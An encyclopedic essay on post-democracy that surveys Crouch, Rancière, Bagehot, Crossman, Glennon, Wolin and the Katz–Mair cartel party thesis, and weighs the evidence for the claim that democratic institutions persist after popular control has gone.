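# Post-democracy: how democratic institutions can outlive popular control

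## What post-democracy means and how it could be shown

Post-democracy is a condition in which democratic institutions still operate but the power to decide has moved to small elites. Citizens vote, parliaments sit and defeated governments leave office peacefully, but the most important decisions come out of dealings between senior politicians and large companies. The British sociologist Colin Crouch gave the word this meaning in a Fabian Society pamphlet, *Coping with post-democracy* (2000), and then in a short book, *Post-Democracy*, published in Italian in 2003 and in English in 2004. In the pamphlet, Crouch described the politics of such a country as "a tightly controlled spectacle" run by rival teams of specialists in persuasion (quoted in Chakrabortty, *Britain is mired in democratic crisis*, 2019). In the book, he wrote that "the forms of democracy remain fully in place" while control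 slips back to privileged elites like those that ruled before democracy (quoted in the article *Fake Democracy*).

### Crouch's account of the decline

Crouch modelled the word on "post-industrial". A post-industrial society, he explained in an interview with Mark Carrigan, still makes and uses industrial goods, but its "energy and innovative drive" have gone elsewhere. A post-democratic society likewise keeps its elections and parliaments as a shell. In *Postdemokratie revisited*, an expanded German edition of his later work, Crouch represents the idea as a parabola. A phenomenon gains importance, peaks and falls back to roughly where it began, but the institutions built at its height outlast it. The curve can be plotted for industry, whose share of national output peaked in the 1970s in most Western economies and now stands near its early level. Democracy has no comparable measure, which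 is much of the reason the thesis is hard to test.

Crouch places the peak of democracy in the 1930s for the United States and Scandinavia, and in the first years after the Second World War for most of Western Europe. Millions of people with little money or status joined parties and associations, which put elites used to getting their way on the defensive. Christian democrats as well as the left came to treat workers' rights, the welfare state and redistributive taxation as normal policy. Critics doubt that democracy was as strong in this period as Crouch's thesis requires. In his view, some decline in political engagement was bound to follow, and several causes then sped it up.

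Crouch's *Post-Democracy* starts with the global firm. Democracy works mainly at the level of the nation state, but the largest economic decisions are now made at a level no national electorate can reach. A company that operates in many countries can also threaten to leave any one of them if it dislikes the taxes or the rules, so governments compete to offer it better terms.

The second cause is the shrinking of the industrial working class and the decline of religion. Crouch (2019) argues in *Post-Democracy and Populism* that most people take little interest in politics and become loyal to a party only through some other identity that is politically meaningful to them. Class and religion were meaningful in this way because people had fought over them for the right to take part in politics. A worker who could not vote because of a property qualification, for example, could easily tell which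 party was on his side. Once every adult had the vote, the struggle became something grandparents talked about, and people in the newer service occupations had never had such a struggle of their own.

Crouch reasoned that if class and religious loyalties weaken with time, they should last longer in Spain and Portugal, which became democracies only in the 1970s. He took the absence of strong xenophobic parties there as support. Vox in Spain and Chega in Portugal have since grown into large nationalist parties. Either the loyalties weakened faster than he expected, or something else was holding those parties back.

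Third, party leaders lose touch with their members and turn to professionals in advertising and market research. (The political scientist Peter Mair reached a related conclusion by studying party organisation.) Crouch's favourite illustration is a scene from British election coverage in which a politician speaks amid a cheerful, carefully varied crowd waving placards. When the camera pulls back, it shows only a handful of supporters in the corner of an empty warehouse on the edge of town. Party staff had handed out the placards shortly before.

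The last cause is the privatisation of public services. Schenner (2015), in *A Comparison of Two Different Post-democratic Theories*, describes this part of the thesis as a change from citizen to consumer, with government modelled on the firm. Contracting out also makes services less directly accountable to voters, because patients and passengers cannot vote a contractor out of office and a minister can answer complaints by pointing to the contract.

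Crouch blames nobody in particular for this, since he thinks the main causes lie beyond anyone's easy control. He described Western countries as moving towards post-democracy but has not claimed that they have reached it. There is "far too much lively politics for that", he told Carrigan in *Post-democracy, post Brexit*. He saw a sign of democracy's remaining health in the ability of movements from outside the elite to force unwelcome questions onto the agenda, as feminism, environmentalism and xenophobic populism had recently done.

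### What Crouch revised

Crouch had the most trouble with the third of those movements. *Post-democracy after the crises* (Crouch, 2020) lists three mistakes in the original book. He paid too much attention to the moments when citizens seize the agenda and too little to the courts, parliaments and rules that protect democracy between such moments. He underestimated the xenophobic form of populism, the politics that sets a single virtuous people against a corrupt elite. He also complained that the middle and lower classes of post-industrial society had no politics of their own, without noticing that parts of feminism were such a politics.

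Other passages had become dated. Crouch had welcomed the internet as a counterweight to corporations, a hope he now calls naive because wealthy backers can pay for huge numbers of targeted messages that look like the spontaneous views of separate people. He thinks the 2008 financial crisis bore out his claim about business lobbying, but that he had missed the special position of banks. In the European debt crisis that followed, the Greek and Italian parliaments, under threat of losing financial help, voted in prime ministers whom creditors and European institutions had picked. Crouch calls these near-perfect examples of post-democracy, though he acknowledges that the outgoing governments had doubtful democratic credentials too. He is more cautious about applying the concept to emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic, because openly sidelining a parliament is cruder than what it was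 meant to describe.

Crouch's revised view of populism deserves some suspicion. By his 2003 standard, a rude challenge from outside the elite was evidence of democratic life. By 2019 he was calling right-wing populism "an extreme extension" of post-democracy. He argues that populist leaders claim to be the sole voice of the people and attack the institutions that would let voters change their minds later, and that some of their campaigns are also stage-managed. He proposes judging newcomers by whether they come to accept the restraints that bind everyone else. But this tests respect for constitutional limits, and a movement that failed it could still have made government do what its voters wanted.

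### Rancière's earlier use of the word

Chakrabortty credits Crouch with coining the term "post-democracy", but the French philosopher Jacques Rancière had already used it to criticise consensus in *La Mésentente*, which Millénaire 3 dates to 1995. Schenner quotes his description of a political idyll in which the common good comes from "an enlightened government of elites buoyed by the confidence of the masses". For Rancière, governing assigns people their shares and places, and politics begins when those without a recognised place dispute the arrangement. That dispute disappears when everyone agrees on what the problems are and who is competent to solve them. Kaczorowski (2022), in *Demokracja w początkach XXI wieku*, accordingly treats the idea as part of a radical criticism of liberal and consensual democracy as such.

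The difference affects what counts as evidence. Crouch argues that companies and politicians have captured decisions that citizens used to influence, and researchers can at least try to measure influence. But a government could follow public opinion closely on every issue and still be post-democratic in Rancière's sense if nobody questioned who counts as part of the public. Existing measurements mostly concern Crouch's version.

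### Terms that the evidence depends on

Popular control is citizens' ability to change what government does by voting, organising or protesting. Residents exercise it when they vote out the councillors behind a road scheme and the new council drops the scheme.

Two narrower terms describe how policy relates to public opinion. Responsiveness is the degree to which policy changes because public preferences change, as when a government raises hospital spending because voters now want more of it. Congruence is agreement between policy and public preferences, whatever the cause. If a country's citizens favour a smoking ban and its health ministry imposed one on medical advice alone, its smoking policy is still congruent with public preferences.

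Decision-makers are accountable when they must explain themselves to others who may remove or overrule them. For example, a minister is accountable if she must answer to parliament for a failed computer system and may lose her post over it.

Delegation means handing a decision one is entitled to make to someone else, as when a parliament lets a central bank set interest rates. Economists and political scientists call the one who delegates the principal and the one who then decides the agent. In an election, the voters are the principal and their representatives are the agents. The usual worry is that the agent knows more than the principal and may want something different. Delegation alone does not show that the principal has lost control, because a principal who can watch the agent and take the decision back still has control.

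Technocracy is government by people chosen for their expertise rather than elected, such as a cabinet of economists and civil servants that takes over in a debt crisis.

Democratic backsliding occurs when those in office weaken elections, rights or courts. Crouch's example is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority and used it to change the constitution and bring the courts under political control. Researchers can identify backsliding from altered laws and dismissed judges, but a checklist of institutions will not reveal post-democracy, if it exists, because the laws stay the same.

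### The problem of proof

Schenner, who is sympathetic to Crouch, remarks that Crouch's book contains no quantitative evidence. Crouch has since said he has to establish that democracy was strong at some time in the fairly recent past and that it has declined. He also needs evidence that the power citizens lost went to a political and corporate elite, because it might have gone to judges or to other countries' governments, or citizens might never have had it.

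Turnout is hard to interpret as evidence of post-democracy. Crouch compares parliamentary elections in the main West European countries in the mid-1980s with the most recent ones as of mid-2019, and finds that turnout fell in every country except Switzerland and Spain. But turnout figures don't distinguish between a citizen who stays at home because either likely government would suit her and one who expects neither to make any difference. To tell contentment from resignation, researchers need other evidence, such as what abstainers say about politicians or whether they vote again when a new party appears.

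Rising turnout is no easier to interpret. Crouch wonders whether the American election of 2020, with turnout of nearly 70 per cent by his figures, marked a turning point away from post-democracy. But he links the rise to growing conflict between ethnic and other identities, which also encourages the populism he considers a worse form of post-democracy.

Comparing policy with opinion can show congruence without showing responsiveness, even though it looks like a more direct test. Congruence means that a policy, P, is close to what the public wants, O, at a given moment. Responsiveness is how much a change in O changes P, other causes being equal, or ΔP/ΔO. Suppose that 70 per cent of the public supports the smoking ban. If support drops to 30 per cent and the ministry, still following its doctors, keeps the ban, then the earlier agreement was a coincidence and ΔP/ΔO is zero. Comparisons between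 groups have the same problem. When rich and average citizens want the same thing and get it, nobody can tell from the result whose wishes counted, so only cases where they disagree are informative.

Even a high value of ΔP/ΔO would not show that citizens control policy. Crouch complains that parties no longer respond to demands citizens have formed for themselves, and instead create the opinion they then follow. In that case policy would track opinion closely and popular control would still be low. A full test would have to trace where the preferences came from, which is much harder than measuring them.

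Another danger is that any outcome could be taken as support for the thesis. The political theorist Stephen Welch makes the opposite diagnosis in *Hyperdemocracy* (2013), arguing that citizens challenge every authority until nothing can be decided. Crouch replies that the two diagnoses amount to the same thing, because politicians who no longer disagree about the country's direction look for differences in private morals or in methods of teaching children to read. He may well be right, but if shrinking and spreading political argument both count as symptoms of post-democracy, neither is much evidence for it, and the same is true of apathy and revolt.

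It helps to break the thesis into smaller claims that could turn out false. *Post-Democratic Party Politics* (Dommett, 2015) does this for parties by examining their agenda-setting, organisation and communication separately. The available evidence divides in a similar way, and each kind bears on a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can help to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
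| Records of turnout, party loyalty and membership | Have citizens withdrawn from elections and parties, and when? | Why they withdrew |
| Statistical tests of policy against opinion surveys | When social groups disagree, whose preferences does policy follow? | How people came to hold those preferences |
| Expert scores of democracy | Do specialists see a loss of influence where procedures are intact? | Whether the scores reflect events or the mood among experts |
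| Comparisons of central banks and regulators | What changes when politicians hand decisions to independent bodies? | Whether the countries already differed in other ways |
| Case studies of governments in debt or facing capital flight | By what steps did outside pressure narrow a government's choices? | How typical the cases are |
| Natural experiments, where an outside event hits some places and spares others | Do economic shocks or cuts cause votes for populist parties? | Whether voters reacted to hardship or to a loss of control |
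| Trials of democratic reforms | Can new procedures give citizens more influence? | Whether the effect survives on a national scale |
| Records of automated systems in government, and experiments with them | Can citizens and officials still check and overturn a decision when software makes or drafts it? | How far the findings carry over to more capable systems |

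## Constitutional theory: ceremonial authority and managed democracy

The idea that an institution can keep its form after losing its power is much older than the word "post-democracy". Walter Bagehot, a journalist who edited *The Economist*, developed it in the 1860s to explain how Britain was governed, and he approved of the arrangement. Two later writers, Richard Crossman and Michael Glennon, turned his argument into a criticism. The American political theorist Sheldon Wolin reached a similar view in a different way, by comparing his own country with the totalitarian states of the twentieth century.

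### Bagehot's two parts of a constitution

In *The English Constitution* (1867), Bagehot divided the constitution into dignified parts, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and efficient parts, which govern. He wanted to describe how government worked in practice, and he rejected the usual descriptions that different people held the legislative, executive and judicial powers and that crown, Lords and Commons balanced one another.

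Bagehot argued that a government must gain authority before it can use it. The dignified parts gain that authority. They "raise the army, though they do not win the battle". Bagehot, who had a very low opinion of the "lower orders", thought that most people neither follow nor understand the business of government but respond to pageantry and to a family on a throne. He also put great weight on habit, since people readily obey whatever their parents obeyed. Old institutions are therefore the best at winning obedience, but they are unlikely to be the best at governing, because the world has changed since they took shape. A country does well if an old body supplies the loyalty and a newer one makes the decisions.

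In Britain the newer body was the cabinet, a committee of leading members of parliament who also ran the executive. Bagehot called this near-fusion of executive and legislative power the "efficient secret" of the constitution. The cabinet owed its existence to the House of Commons, but it could dissolve the Commons and appeal to the voters.

Power can pass from a dignified part of the constitution to an efficient one without any change in the law. The legal scholar Adam Tomkins writes in *The Republican Monarchy Revisited* (2002) that the formal constitution "altered not one jot" as ministers took over the crown's powers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Bagehot thought the monarchy acted as a disguise that let the real rulers change "without heedless people knowing it".

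Bagehot described power moving from a hereditary monarch to ministers who answered to an elected chamber, which is why he could say that a republic had "insinuated itself beneath the folds of a Monarchy". Crouch worries about power moving in the opposite direction. So the fact that an office has become ceremonial does not by itself show that citizens have lost anything, because that depends on who has the power now.

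Bagehot did not think that the voters controlled policy either. In his introduction to the second edition, he recalled that the electors of the 1860s had merely chosen between two rich people put up by two parties of the rich. He wrote that they could no more have originated the policies of those parliaments than they could have made the solar system. If he was right, even the minority who could vote had little control. The Reform Act of 1867 then gave the vote to many working men, and Bagehot feared that both parties would now bid for their support.

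### What the British monarch kept and sometimes regained

In Bagehot's account, George III, who reigned from 1760 to 1820, was the government under Lord North, and North carried on a war he hated because the king approved of it. The framers of the United States constitution had suffered under this king and took the monarch to be the real British executive. By the 1860s the monarch had lost this power, and Queen Victoria could not even veto a bill. Bagehot remarked that she would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her.

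In Bagehot's account, the crown keeps the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He argued that a sensible monarch would want no others, because these give influence to someone who no longer decides. After a long reign, the monarch remembers what happened when an earlier government tried a policy that a minister now proposes. The minister can ignore a civil servant who points this out, but finds it harder to ignore a king. Bagehot observed that no man can argue on his knees, and Lord Chatham, the most imperious politician of his day, used to kneel at George III's bedside while they did business.

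In 1852 Lord John Russell read to the Commons a memorandum that showed how Victoria understood her position. In it she required Lord Palmerston, as foreign secretary, to state clearly what he proposed, so that she would know what she was approving, and not to alter a measure once she had approved it. Most of her paperwork was less interesting. Lord Thurlow had told George III that there was no sense in reading one class of documents before signing them, because he could not understand them. Officials face the same difficulty when they sign what software has drafted.

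Outsiders cannot tell how much influence the three rights have given the monarch. As Tomkins points out, the weekly meeting between monarch and prime minister is confidential and reportedly takes place without advisers. The few people who know whether it affects government do not reveal it. Bagehot defended this secrecy on the grounds that people would stop revering the monarchy if they could inspect it.

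Ceremonial offices can also recover power. Tomkins explains that the law still let the monarch appoint anyone as prime minister and refuse assent to any bill. Conventions, which are binding habits that no court enforces, prevented her from doing so. But conventions grow out of routine and give little guidance when the routine breaks down, as it did in 1957 and 1963, when a prime minister left without an obvious successor, and in 1974, when no party won a majority. The House of Lords, which Bagehot had placed mainly among the dignified parts, vetoed a Liberal government's budget in 1909, and removing its veto took two general elections and the Parliament Act of 1911. In 1975 the governor-general of Australia, the Queen's representative there, dismissed a prime minister who had a majority in the lower house.

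These events are rare, and they are consistent with Bagehot's account if "dignified" describes how people currently use an office, whatever the law allows. The account would be wrong if a monarch regularly refused bills or chose ministers against the wishes of the Commons, and politicians gave way. His separate claim that reverence wins obedience has weaker support, since many parliamentary republics are stable without the mystique of a hereditary monarch, though most of them keep a ceremonial president.

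### Crossman's demotion of the cabinet

In his 1963 introduction to a new edition of Bagehot, the Labour politician Crossman (1964) accepted Bagehot's account as correct for the period from 1832 to 1867. After that, he argued, the mass electorate created mass parties, and party discipline took away the independence on which the power of the Commons had rested. The Commons became dignified, in Bagehot's sense, and then the cabinet did too. He placed "the final transformation of Cabinet Government into Prime Ministerial Government" in the years since the war. In his view, cabinet meetings mostly made decisions that the prime minister had taken elsewhere look collective.

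The Conservative politician Angus Maude (1963), in *Bagehot Revised*, agreed with most of Crossman's details but complained that he never settled where power had gone. At different points Crossman placed it with the party machines, the Whitehall bureaucracy, the leading parliamentarians and the prime minister. Maude thought the transfer was more superficial. Members of parliament had moved their arguments from the floor of the House to party committees upstairs, but they still chose the party leaders who became prime ministers. The cabinet delegated decisions to committees, but these were made up of its own members.

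Crossman's claim is also open to doubt because people had made similar ones long before him. *The power of the Prime Minister* (Blick and Jones, 2010) found such complaints about almost every forceful premier since Robert Walpole in the early eighteenth century. Lord Grenville described the last period of William Pitt the Younger, who died in office in 1806, as "a government of one man alone". Either Grenville exaggerated, as later critics may have done too, or prime ministers after Pitt had little room to become more dominant. Blick and Jones conclude that a prime minister's power rises and falls with circumstances.

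Blick and Jones also show why prime ministerial power is hard to measure. The full cabinet met 93 times in 1921, under David Lloyd George, and 59 times in 1923, under his two successors. Judged by meetings alone, Lloyd George would seem more collegial than them, but people who watched him at work thought him far more domineering. A better sign of change is the prime minister's staff, which reached 782 in 2005–6, over 500 more than in any period before Tony Blair took office. Blick and Jones see this growth as a partial return to eighteenth-century arrangements, when most premiers ran the Treasury, and they doubt that a larger staff necessarily brings more control.

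The Harvard Crimson's *Bagehot Updated* (1975) notes that Crossman first entered the cabinet in 1964, the year after his introduction appeared. According to a lecture published by the Parliament of Australia, he came to criticise Harold Wilson for failing to give clear strategic direction, in effect for not being presidential enough. George Brown resigned from the same government because he thought Wilson was too presidential. If ministers could not agree about whether the cabinet still governed, outsiders should be careful about concluding that it no longer did.

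Cabinets have sometimes forced prime ministers to abandon a policy or resign, which counts against Crossman's claim that prime ministerial government had replaced cabinet government. Margaret Thatcher resigned in 1990 after most of her cabinet told her that she could not win the leadership contest, and Boris Johnson announced his resignation in 2022 after dozens of ministers quit. Crossman may have described some premierships well, but the change was not permanent.

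### Glennon's double government

Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University and former legal counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to know why Barack Obama kept so many of the counter-terrorism policies he had campaigned against. To answer this, his *National Security and Double Government* (2014) applies Bagehot's distinction between the dignified and efficient parts of government. In Glennon's account, the dignified part of American national security is Congress, the presidency and the courts, which he calls "Madisonian" after James Madison. The efficient part is a "Trumanite" network of senior military and intelligence officials, named after President Harry Truman. The National Security Act of 1947, passed under Truman, created the CIA and the National Security Council (Tufts Now, *Shadow Government*, 2014). In a review of Glennon's book, the political scientist Clifford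 Bob puts the network at several hundred people.

Glennon describes the network as having no leader or formal structure, so it can hold power without a plot. Its members respond to incentives. An official who exaggerates a threat risks less than one who misses an attack, and emergencies bring the agencies more money and authority. Reason's *National Security State* adds that officials set out the options that politicians choose from. The public still respects the elected institutions and believes they are in charge.

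Glennon's evidence is mostly a list of policies that did not change from George W. Bush to Obama. The Guantánamo prison stayed open, the government still claimed the power to hold American terrorism suspects in military custody without trial, and the surveillance programmes continued. Some policies became harsher. By September 2012 Obama had authorised 283 drone strikes in Pakistan, about six times as many as Bush had in eight years. In its first term his administration used the Espionage Act of 1917 eight times against people who leaked secrets, compared with three times in the previous 92 years.

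Continuity is weak evidence of lost control, however. Obama may have changed his mind when he saw the secret intelligence, or feared that voters would blame him for an attack. Guantánamo stayed open partly because Congress barred the transfer of its prisoners to the United States, which suggests that an elected body had real power. A sixfold increase in strikes looks more like a president's choice than a policy he was unable to stop. A president cannot control a programme he does not know about, so a 2013 newspaper report that Glennon cites is much stronger evidence for his argument. In it, officials said that Obama had not known until that summer that American agencies were spying on the leaders of allied countries.

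Glennon's theory is best tested by cases in which politicians and agencies disagreed, and politicians have won several of these. Obama ended the CIA's brutal interrogation programme, as Glennon acknowledges. The *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, published by the University of Virginia's law school, calls his theory "only partly correct" and points out that the White House led the policy changes on Iran, Israel and Cuba. In 2021 Joe Biden withdrew all American troops from Afghanistan, although senior generals had recommended keeping about 2,500 there.

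Congress has a more mixed record. In 2015 it stopped the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. This limited the agency, but it came two years after Edward Snowden leaked the programme, and intelligence chiefs had by then accepted the change. An earlier case began with the mining of Nicaragua's harbours, which Glennon, in remarks reported by Common Dreams (2014), describes as a policy that originated inside the bureaucracy. Congress cut off military aid to the Nicaraguan rebels in 1984, but members of the National Security Council staff secretly kept them supplied, partly with money from arms sales to Iran. These officials evaded Congress, but President Ronald Reagan wanted the rebels to have help, so the affair is poor evidence that officials controlled the president.

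These cases show that Glennon goes too far in calling presidential control "nominal". They fit a narrower claim, that the agencies have most freedom when a programme is secret and nobody outside knows there is anything to object to. The best evidence against that claim would be several secret programmes that presidents or congressional committees had stopped against the agencies' advice before any leak. Such interventions would also be secret, so even the narrower claim is hard to test.

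Glennon later argued that the image of harmony between elected officials and the security bureaucracy collapsed during Donald Trump's first presidency, according to the Cato Institute's *National Security and the Image of Public Harmony*. By Bagehot's logic, the agencies should then have lost power, because they relied on public respect for elected institutions. If they went on deciding policy as before, they did not need the image of harmony. Defenders of the double-government theory can't treat both quiet agreement and open conflict as proof of the network's control.

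### Wolin's inverted totalitarianism

Glennon wrote only about national security, but Wolin, who taught at Berkeley and Princeton, wrote about American government as a whole in *Democracy Incorporated* (2008). He had introduced the term "inverted totalitarianism" in a 2003 newspaper article, according to LoveReading's *Sheldon S. Wolin*. The term refers to a system in which corporations and the state rule together by keeping citizens passive, while elections continue.

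Wolin calls the system "inverted" because it differs from Nazi Germany in several ways. The Nazis mobilised people with rallies, uniforms and a mass party, but the inverted system works best if citizens stay out of politics. What I Just Read's *Democracy Incorporated* (2023), a set of reader's notes on the book, quotes his remark that Americans learned as consumers "to welcome change and private pleasures while accepting political passivity". The Nazi state also subordinated business to its aims, whereas Wolin saw an "increasingly open cohabitation between the corporation and the state" in the United States after the Second World War, with firms as partners in government. Finally, the inverted system keeps the competitive elections that the Nazis abolished.

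Managed democracy is Wolin's name for what those elections become. People vote freely, but party leaders, donors and media companies have already narrowed the candidates and the subjects of debate. Princeton University Press's summary of *Democracy Incorporated* describes the public as "shepherded, not sovereign". Naked Capitalism's *Chris Hedges and Sheldon Wolin on Inverted Totalitarianism as a Threat* (2014) reproduces an interview that covers two pro-corporate parties and the fate of popular candidates who challenge them.

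Wolin's opening example is very close to Bagehot's theatre. He compares *Triumph of the Will*, a Nazi propaganda film, with the television pictures of George W. Bush landing on an aircraft carrier to celebrate victory in Iraq. In both cases, he argues, the viewer takes part in a ceremony without having any power. Bagehot wanted the show because it let able people govern undisturbed, and Wolin objects to it for the same reason. (The political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair have described elections themselves as a dignified part of the constitution.)

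Many readers will think the label totalitarianism absurd, because totalitarian governments ban rival parties and imprison critics, whereas Wolin published his criticism with a leading university press. Even the sympathetic reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Book of the Week* admits that his view "might seem exaggerated and Orwellian". It is also unclear whether Wolin was describing the present or warning about the future. Hedges (2009), in *A warning of creeping totalitarianism in U.S*, takes him to predict that the country will become totalitarian unless it changes course, whereas the publisher's summary presents managed democracy as the better possibility and unrestrained corporate power as the worse. Wolin's claim about passive citizens would be just as strong without the word totalitarianism, which Alexis de Tocqueville did not need when he described a mild servitude that could coexist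 with the outward forms of freedom.

Adrian Pabst, in *On the Retreat and Self-Erosion of Democracy*, objects that Wolin and Crouch concentrate too much on large firms. In his view, democracy produces its own oligarchy as elected representatives turn into a self-serving elite, and governments use emergencies to exceed the mandates voters gave them. His examples include counter-terrorism laws after 2001 and the bank bailouts of 2008. Wolin's theory implies that a strict limit on corporate money in politics would give citizens a good deal of control, while Pabst's implies that much of the oligarchy would remain.

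Like Crouch's thesis, Wolin's can be made to fit both apathy and revolt, but the contrast with Nazism suggests that a managed democracy should not have mass rallies, rising turnout or outsiders who defeat the candidates preferred by party leaders and large donors. Trump's winning of the Republican nomination in 2016 is therefore awkward for Wolin's thesis. It weakens his claim about corporate power less, because Trump's government later cut the main corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent.

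That claim would be weakened if popular laws regularly passed despite the united opposition of the companies they affected. In 2022 Congress allowed Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to negotiate the prices of some drugs. Large majorities of the public had supported this for years, while the pharmaceutical industry had fought it. The public got its way, but only nearly two decades after Congress had prohibited such negotiation in 2003. A single law is not enough to confirm or refute the claim.

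## Party organisation: the cartel party thesis and its tests

Crouch complains that party leaders have lost touch with their members, and Wolin complains that elections offer citizens little real choice. In *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy*, Richard Katz and Peter Mair (1995) proposed a mechanism that could produce both problems. They argue that established parties have come to depend on state resources and to share them with their rivals, so that no major party suffers much when it loses an election. They call such a party a cartel party, after the cartels in which firms agree to limit competition. *From cartel to crusade* (Martin and Krouwel 2026), a reassessment in *Party Politics*, describes the idea as one of the most common axioms in the comparative study of parties, but the evidence for it is weaker than that status suggests.

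### Four types of party

Katz and Mair classify parties by their position between the state and civil society, meaning citizens and the associations they form. In the nineteenth century, when only property owners could vote, voters and rulers often came from the same families and circles. The cadre party was a committee of such people and needed little organisation.

Mass parties grew up among the people this system shut out. They had no rich patrons, so they collected small subscriptions from many members and ran their own newspapers. A congress of members had the final say over the programme, and the party's representatives in parliament were supposed to carry it out on behalf of one social group, such as industrial workers. Voters could therefore control policy in advance by choosing between programmes.

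The older parties could not fully copy this model, because farmers or industrialists alone would always be a minority. They recruited members but sought votes from every class. The mass parties later also began to seek votes from every class, because their supporters had won the rights that once united them, the welfare state had taken over services the party used to provide, and television let leaders address everyone at once. In these catch-all parties, leaders wrote the programme and voters judged the results afterwards. The parties acted as brokers, taking demands from society to the state and defending the state's policies to the public. Katz and Mair observe that a broker who can use the state for clients can also use it for himself, and they think this led to the cartel party.

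| Type | Period | Place between civil society and state | Main source of money | Role of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadre | 19th century | Where the two overlap | Personal contacts | The leaders are the only members |
| Mass | 1880–1960 | Rooted in civil society, with representatives in the state | Members' fees | Leaders answer to them |
| Catch-all | From 1945 | Broker between the two | Contributions from many sources | They cheer for the leaders |
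| Cartel | From 1970 | Part of the state | State subsidies | Little distinguishes them from other supporters |

The periods overlap because old types survive alongside new ones. Katz and Mair also warn that these are pure types, which real parties resemble to varying degrees.

### How the cartel works

The mechanism starts with a shortage of money, because party membership failed to keep up with the growth of electorates while campaigns became much more expensive. Parties in government could solve this by legislating for public subsidies. The amount a party receives often depends on its votes or seats at the previous election, which favours parties that already exist. Governments also regulate broadcasting, and their rules can give established parties better access to it.

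A party that depends on the state for income could be ruined if losing office cut that income off. Rival parties can protect one another from this because all of them can survive together, even though only one policy can be in force at a time. Opposition parties therefore keep their subsidies, and in Ireland and the United Kingdom they received more than the governing parties. Opposition parties may also run a region or keep a share of public appointments. In Italy, the major parties divided public jobs among themselves, and this sometimes included the Communists, who were officially in opposition.

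Ordinary members lose influence even if they gain formal rights. Members who vote for the leader by post find it harder to organise a rebellion than delegates who meet at a congress, and the leader can appeal to them directly, bypassing local activists. The party still looks more democratic than one that leaves the choice to a congress, because every member can vote.

Meanwhile the parties adopt more similar programmes and compete over who would manage the country better. Politicians with long careers start to see their opponents as fellow professionals who also want job security. Voters can then replace the government but change little of what it does, and they cannot punish the losers severely. Katz and Mair conclude that elections become "dignified" parts of the constitution in Bagehot's sense. They provide a peaceful ritual for renewing the leadership, which also learns from them how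 satisfied the public is.

This conclusion goes further than the examples in the article. Shared jobs and generous subsidies show that parties cooperate over the rewards of office. To show that elections had become mainly ceremonial, Katz and Mair would also need cases in which voters wanted a different policy and the main parties jointly kept it off the ballot.

It may not be a fault, either, that losing an election does parties little harm. The political scientist Arend Lijphart admires "consensus" democracies, in which parties share power and the losers of an election remain fairly satisfied. Katz (2016), in *The cartel party, consensus democracy and democracy without politics*, points out that this closely resembles a party cartel. He thinks both weaken politicians' incentive to do what voters want, though he leaves open whether consensus democracy produces better government.

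### What the tests found

In *The Cartel Party Thesis*, Katz and Mair (2009) responded to years of criticism by dividing their argument into its core components and clarifying what they meant by cartelisation and collusion. They also acknowledged that the German scholar Otto Kirchheimer had written of a "state-party cartel" in the 1950s. They now argued that parties use state resources to limit competition and "ensure their own electoral success", whereas in their 1995 article they had written of the parties' "collective survival". The newer wording is easier to refute, because a party can survive on half its former vote, but few people would call that electoral success.

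Supporters of the thesis also changed their minds about where to expect cartels. In 1995 Katz and Mair expected them mainly in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Finland, Norway and Sweden, where parties were used to cooperating and received generous state support. They thought Britain was the least likely case because its politics were adversarial. Ten years later Katz and Mark Blyth argued that cartels were more likely in countries with majoritarian politics, of which Britain is the standard example. Unless supporters choose between these predictions, finding a cartel in either kind of country will seem to confirm the thesis.

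The claim about money has good support in Germany. According to the parties' official reports, the state provided some 30 to 40 per cent of the income of party organisations. In the 1990s it paid for about 70 per cent of the budgets of the two largest parties' national headquarters. These figures leave out public money for parliamentary groups and party foundations. Local branches still relied mainly on membership fees, so the leaders could manage without their members more easily than the branches could.

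Established parties' dependence on state subsidies does not show that the subsidies keep competitors out. Herbert Kitschelt (2004), in *Diversification and Reconfiguration of Party Systems in Postindustrial Democracies*, reports that even in Katz and Mair's data, changes in public funding were not associated with the electoral fortunes of established parties. He also compared 18 democracies, counting a party as established if it averaged at least 5 per cent of the vote in the 1960s. By the last election of the 1990s, these parties had lost votes in every country, by an average of about 20 percentage points. Most of the votes went to new parties of the libertarian left, such as the Greens, or the authoritarian right.

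Subsidies may still have softened the losses. In the six countries where Katz and Mair most expected cartels, established parties lost 18 points on average, only slightly less than the 21 they lost in the other twelve. In Britain, supposedly the least likely case, they lost only 14, though the British voting system protects large parties anyway. Vote totals also do not show how long the new parties lasted, and a subsidy that let newcomers win seats once but not build an organisation would still help the incumbents.

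Kitschelt thinks Katz and Mair had the history backwards. In his view, the real cartels were older arrangements in which parties traded public jobs, housing and contracts for support, and these collapsed in the 1980s and 1990s as the state industries behind them declined. He scored each country from 0 to 5 for such exchanges and found that the scores correlated strongly (0.74) with the established parties' losses. But Italy, Austria and Japan have both the highest scores and the largest losses, and without them the correlation in his table falls to about 0.1. His explanation fits those three countries well but does little to explain why established parties declined elsewhere.

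A further test is whether parties are becoming alike. Masi and Pizzimenti's *Birds of a Feather Flock Together?* measured how much party organisations varied, using 228 cases from 11 West European countries between the 1970s and the 2010s. It found no pattern of convergence across countries. The cultural, legal and economic changes that were supposed to push parties towards a single model were also not related to party change in the expected way.

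Scholars agree more widely that party programmes have converged. Rudy Andeweg (2019), in *Peter Mair on representative democracy*, accepts that they have, but cites research by Russell Dalton and colleagues which found that voters could still tell parties apart and that the differences still affected policy. Convergence is also poor evidence of collusion, because parties competing hard for the same centrist voters would converge too.

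The position on which parties converge is more informative. *Vox populi vox dei tacit collusion in politics* presents a model in which parties that collude on an issue may adopt similar positions that differ from the one preferred by the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. A researcher would therefore look for issues on which the main parties agree with one another but disagree with most of the public. The paper uses the model to explain patterns in Swedish survey data.

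In *Collapse of the cartel*, Martin uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for parties that collude to control elections and access to office, depend heavily on subsidies they have legislated for themselves, and withdraw from civil society. He concludes that few, if any, parties in Western Europe meet these conditions. Using a less demanding definition, a 2024 comparison of six established and six new Danish parties found more cartel traits in both groups than earlier research had, mixed with traits of other party types. If new parties also take on these traits, the cartel model may describe how modern parties are run better than it describes established parties keeping newcomers out.

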